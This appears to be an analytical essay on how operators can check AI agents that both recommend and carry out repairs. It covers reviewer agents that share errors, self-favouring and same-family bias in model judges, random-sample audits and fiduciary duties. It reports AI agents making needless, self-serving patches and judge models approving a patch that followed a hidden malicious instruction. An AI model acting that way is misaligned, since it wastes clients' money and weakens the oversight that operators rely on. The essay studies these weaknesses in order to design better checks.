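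Clients could look for models with different behavior as well as different names. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well a compression program could shorten their answers together. The pairs that wrote most differently had about half as many shared errors beyond chance as the pairs that wrote most alike. They argue that comparisons of agents should cover the whole set-up, including instructions, memory and tools, though they tested only the models.

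The second agent should also not see the first one's conclusion. Song describes an earlier pilot in which later reviewers could read earlier reviewers' decisions and only confirmed them.

### Whether models favour their own work

A model that reviews its own work may judge it too leniently as well as miss its errors. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the same code or action both when it appeared in the conversation as something the model had just done and when a user presented it in a new conversation. Models often rated it as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce this bias. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code when the patch appeared to be its own.

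The bias was strongest for bad work, where a reviewer is most useful. In another test, a model rated a working patch higher than a failing one 99% of the time when it reviewed patches in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Moving the review to a new conversation is therefore an easy improvement, although in Song's experiment Claude caught no more of the planted errors that way. A new conversation may help more with lenient ratings than with missed errors.

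Judges can also favour models related to them. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four older families judge pairs of answers written by other models. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges. Much of the effect may come from familiarity, because the judges also favoured text they found easy to predict. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, so choosing a judge from another company does not fully solve the problem.

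The main challenge to these findings is that a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, so it will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance and appear biased. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often chose the replacement about as readily. Roughly half of the earlier findings they re-examined were no longer statistically significant.

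This weakens the evidence that models prefer their own answers, but it does not explain Khullar's result, where the work stayed the same and only its place in the conversation changed. It also gives an operator little reason to trust the judge, because a judge that errs on the same cases as the agent will approve needless patches whether or not it recognises a related model's work.

### What shared errors cost

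An invented example shows how much depends on the reviewer's errors. An agent proposes 100 interventions, 40 of which are unneeded. One reviewer catches 70% of the unneeded ones. Another, which shares many of the agent's errors, catches only 40%. Each reviewer also blocks 10% of the 60 needed interventions.

| Result | No reviewer | Reviewer with different errors | Reviewer with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
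| Unneeded interventions that go ahead | 40 | 12 | 24 |
| Needed interventions that go ahead | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Needed interventions lost | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The reviewer with different errors prevents 28 unneeded interventions and 6 needed ones. Leaving aside its fee, it is worth having if preventing a needed intervention is less than 4.7 times as bad as making an unneeded one. For the reviewer with shared errors, the limit is 2.7 times.

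The operator would see only the totals in its records, 34 rejections from one reviewer and 22 from the other, and might take the lower number as a sign that the agent was doing well. To find out which reviewer is better, someone has to investigate a sample of the approved proposals.

Adding a third agent may not help either. If it made the same mistakes as the reviewer with shared errors, 24 unneeded interventions would still go ahead. If its errors were unrelated to that reviewer's and it also caught 40% of the unneeded interventions, about 14 would go ahead, but it would block about 5 more needed ones.

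Review is also less useful when the agent already makes few unneeded proposals. If only 10 of the 100 proposals are unneeded, the better reviewer blocks 7 of them, along with 9 needed ones. A company that improves its agent, for example by telling it that it may leave the code alone, should check whether the reviewer still does more good than harm.

### Later review of a random sample

A company can investigate some cases afterwards instead of checking every case beforehand. In *DECIDE*, Kaboré, Ridde and colleagues (2019) tried something similar with caesareans, randomly dividing 22 hospitals in Burkina Faso into two groups. In one group, committees regularly compared recent caesareans with written criteria and told the staff what they found. The staff also received training and weekly text-message reminders.

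The share of caesareans that were unnecessary fell from 19.0% to 6.6% in these hospitals and rose from 18.3% to 23.3% in the others. The programme did not pay anyone to change, so it seems to have worked by correcting habits and gaps in knowledge. It is therefore relevant to agents that overtreat because of their training. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, lists few measures of this type that have been shown to reduce caesareans safely. They include this kind of audit and mandatory second opinions, each combined with guidelines.

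The trial cannot separate the effect of the audits from the effects of the training and reminders. Some of the improvement may also reflect better record-keeping, since the researchers judged need from hospital records. The committees reviewed only operations that had taken place, not cases where women needed one and did not get it. Newborn deaths around the time of birth rose slightly among caesarean deliveries in the audited hospitals and fell in the others. The difference could easily be chance, but anyone trying to reduce overtreatment should watch for this kind of harm.

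The time needed to check an AI agent's work depends on the size of the sample, not on the agent's total output. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 patches a year, and engineers investigate 200 chosen at random and find that 80 were needless. The true share of needless patches is probably between 33% and 47%, which is precise enough to show that something is wrong. At an hour per patch, investigating the sample takes 200 hours, while investigating every patch would take 10,000. A developer can also use the results to retrain the model.

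Review afterwards cannot undo the harm in the cases it examines, and a small sample will miss rare but serious mistakes. It also fails if the operator chooses the sample, if the reviewers see the agent's explanation first, or if nothing happens when they find a problem. When the bias comes from revenue, the findings need to affect what the operator earns. For example, the operator could use the sample to estimate what share of the year's patches were needless, then refund that share of the year's bill.

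### A duty of loyalty to the client

Lawyers and trustees have a legal duty to put their clients' interests before their own. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that companies owe a similar duty to people who use their AI assistants over long periods. The company controls how the assistant behaves and has designed it to invite users' trust, and users cannot check whose interests it serves. A duty of this kind lets the same party recommend and perform an intervention but restricts what that party may gain.

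The duty comes with a rule for conflicts of interest. The company must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it cannot, it must neutralise the conflict so that the company's judgement is not affected. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity.

For a maintenance agent, an operator could eliminate the conflict by earning the same profit whether the agent writes a patch or explains why none is needed. To neutralise it, Lange's proposals would have the operator:

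- keep the staff responsible for commercial targets apart from those who design the agent;
- have outsiders review its training and testing;
- record the reasons for design decisions;
- make named people answerable for them.

An operator that could not do this would have to stop selling repairs that its own agent recommends.

Lange doubts that AI companies can easily neutralise the conflict of interest. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so a firm can change one without changing the other. But a company may train a commercial assistant on measures of how much people use it. The commercial aim then becomes part of how the assistant judges what to say, and the two are hard to separate with current methods.

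This argument is strongest for companions and general assistants, whose operators earn more when people keep using them. A repair fee should be easier to keep out of training, because developers can train a coding model without any sales figures. The problem returns if customers renew because they like seeing patches and the operator keeps whichever version gets the most renewals.

The duty's main advantage is that a client need not prove that a particular repair was unnecessary. In Lange's example, a trustee who invests a client's money in a business from which she personally profits has broken her duty even if the investment does well. The duty suits credence goods because the client can seldom tell whether he needed the service but may be able to find out how the operator earns its money.

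It deals less directly with a habit learned in training. Lange treats reliance on a flawed measure of what users want as a breach of the duty of care, a separate duty to act competently. The breach becomes disloyalty if the company knows about the flaw and leaves it in place because correcting it would cost money. By this reasoning, an operator whose agent makes needless patches out of habit is at first careless, and becomes disloyal if it sees the habit in its tests and keeps charging for the patches.

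Lange makes a moral and legal argument but does not test whether such a duty would change what companies do. He also limits the duty to long-term relationships where users come to rely on the assistant, so it might not cover a business that buys a single repair. Critics of earlier proposals for digital platforms, including Lina Khan and David Pozen, objected that the conflict of interest is part of the platforms' business model, that regulators could not enforce the duty at that scale, and that adopting it could displace stronger rules. Operators would also have an incentive to follow the wording of the duty while keeping the profit, as some medical practices did after self-referral laws.

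### When one agent should do both

Separation takes time, and the delay can do more harm than a needless intervention. Suppose an online shop loses $500 for every minute its payment page is down, and an agent can restart the page at once or wait ten minutes for a reviewer. A needless restart costs $100. Waiting costs $5,000 if the fault is real, so the agent should act immediately if more than about one in fifty alarms is real. Similarly, a hospital does not want a surgeon to wait for a second opinion while a patient bleeds.

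A joint role also makes sense for actions that cost little and are easy to reverse. If 30% of an agent's restarts are needless and each of those wastes $1, even a perfect reviewer would save an average of only 30 cents per restart, so a $2 review would waste money. But an action is only reversible in practice if somebody notices that it was wrong. Engineers can remove a needless patch in seconds, but they may never learn that it was needless, and other programmers may build on it. A joint role therefore suits restarting a page better than changing its code.

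Sometimes an agent can learn what is wrong only by acting, like the mechanic who has to open a transmission to diagnose it. *RoboQuest* (2026) tested AI agents that control robots on tasks where some information stays hidden until the robot acts. For all three models whose failures it analysed, the most common cause was that the agent never obtained the evidence it needed (43–46% of failures). For two of them, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, more than half of these failures involved hiding places the robot had never opened.

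An agent that had to ask permission before opening each container would probably look in even fewer of them. But opening a container is only an inspection, and approval could be required just for repairs. For example, a company can let an agent run a program, read its logs and try a patch on a test copy, while someone else decides whether to change the version that customers use. The agent still learns most of what it would learn by acting, and whoever makes the decision has the trial results as well as the agent's opinion.

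This division works less well if the knowledge comes only from making many real repairs and seeing how they turn out. Cardiologists who performed angioplasties were better at choosing which patients should have an invasive procedure. An AI judge that never makes repairs could still learn from other agents' repairs if their operators record and share the results.
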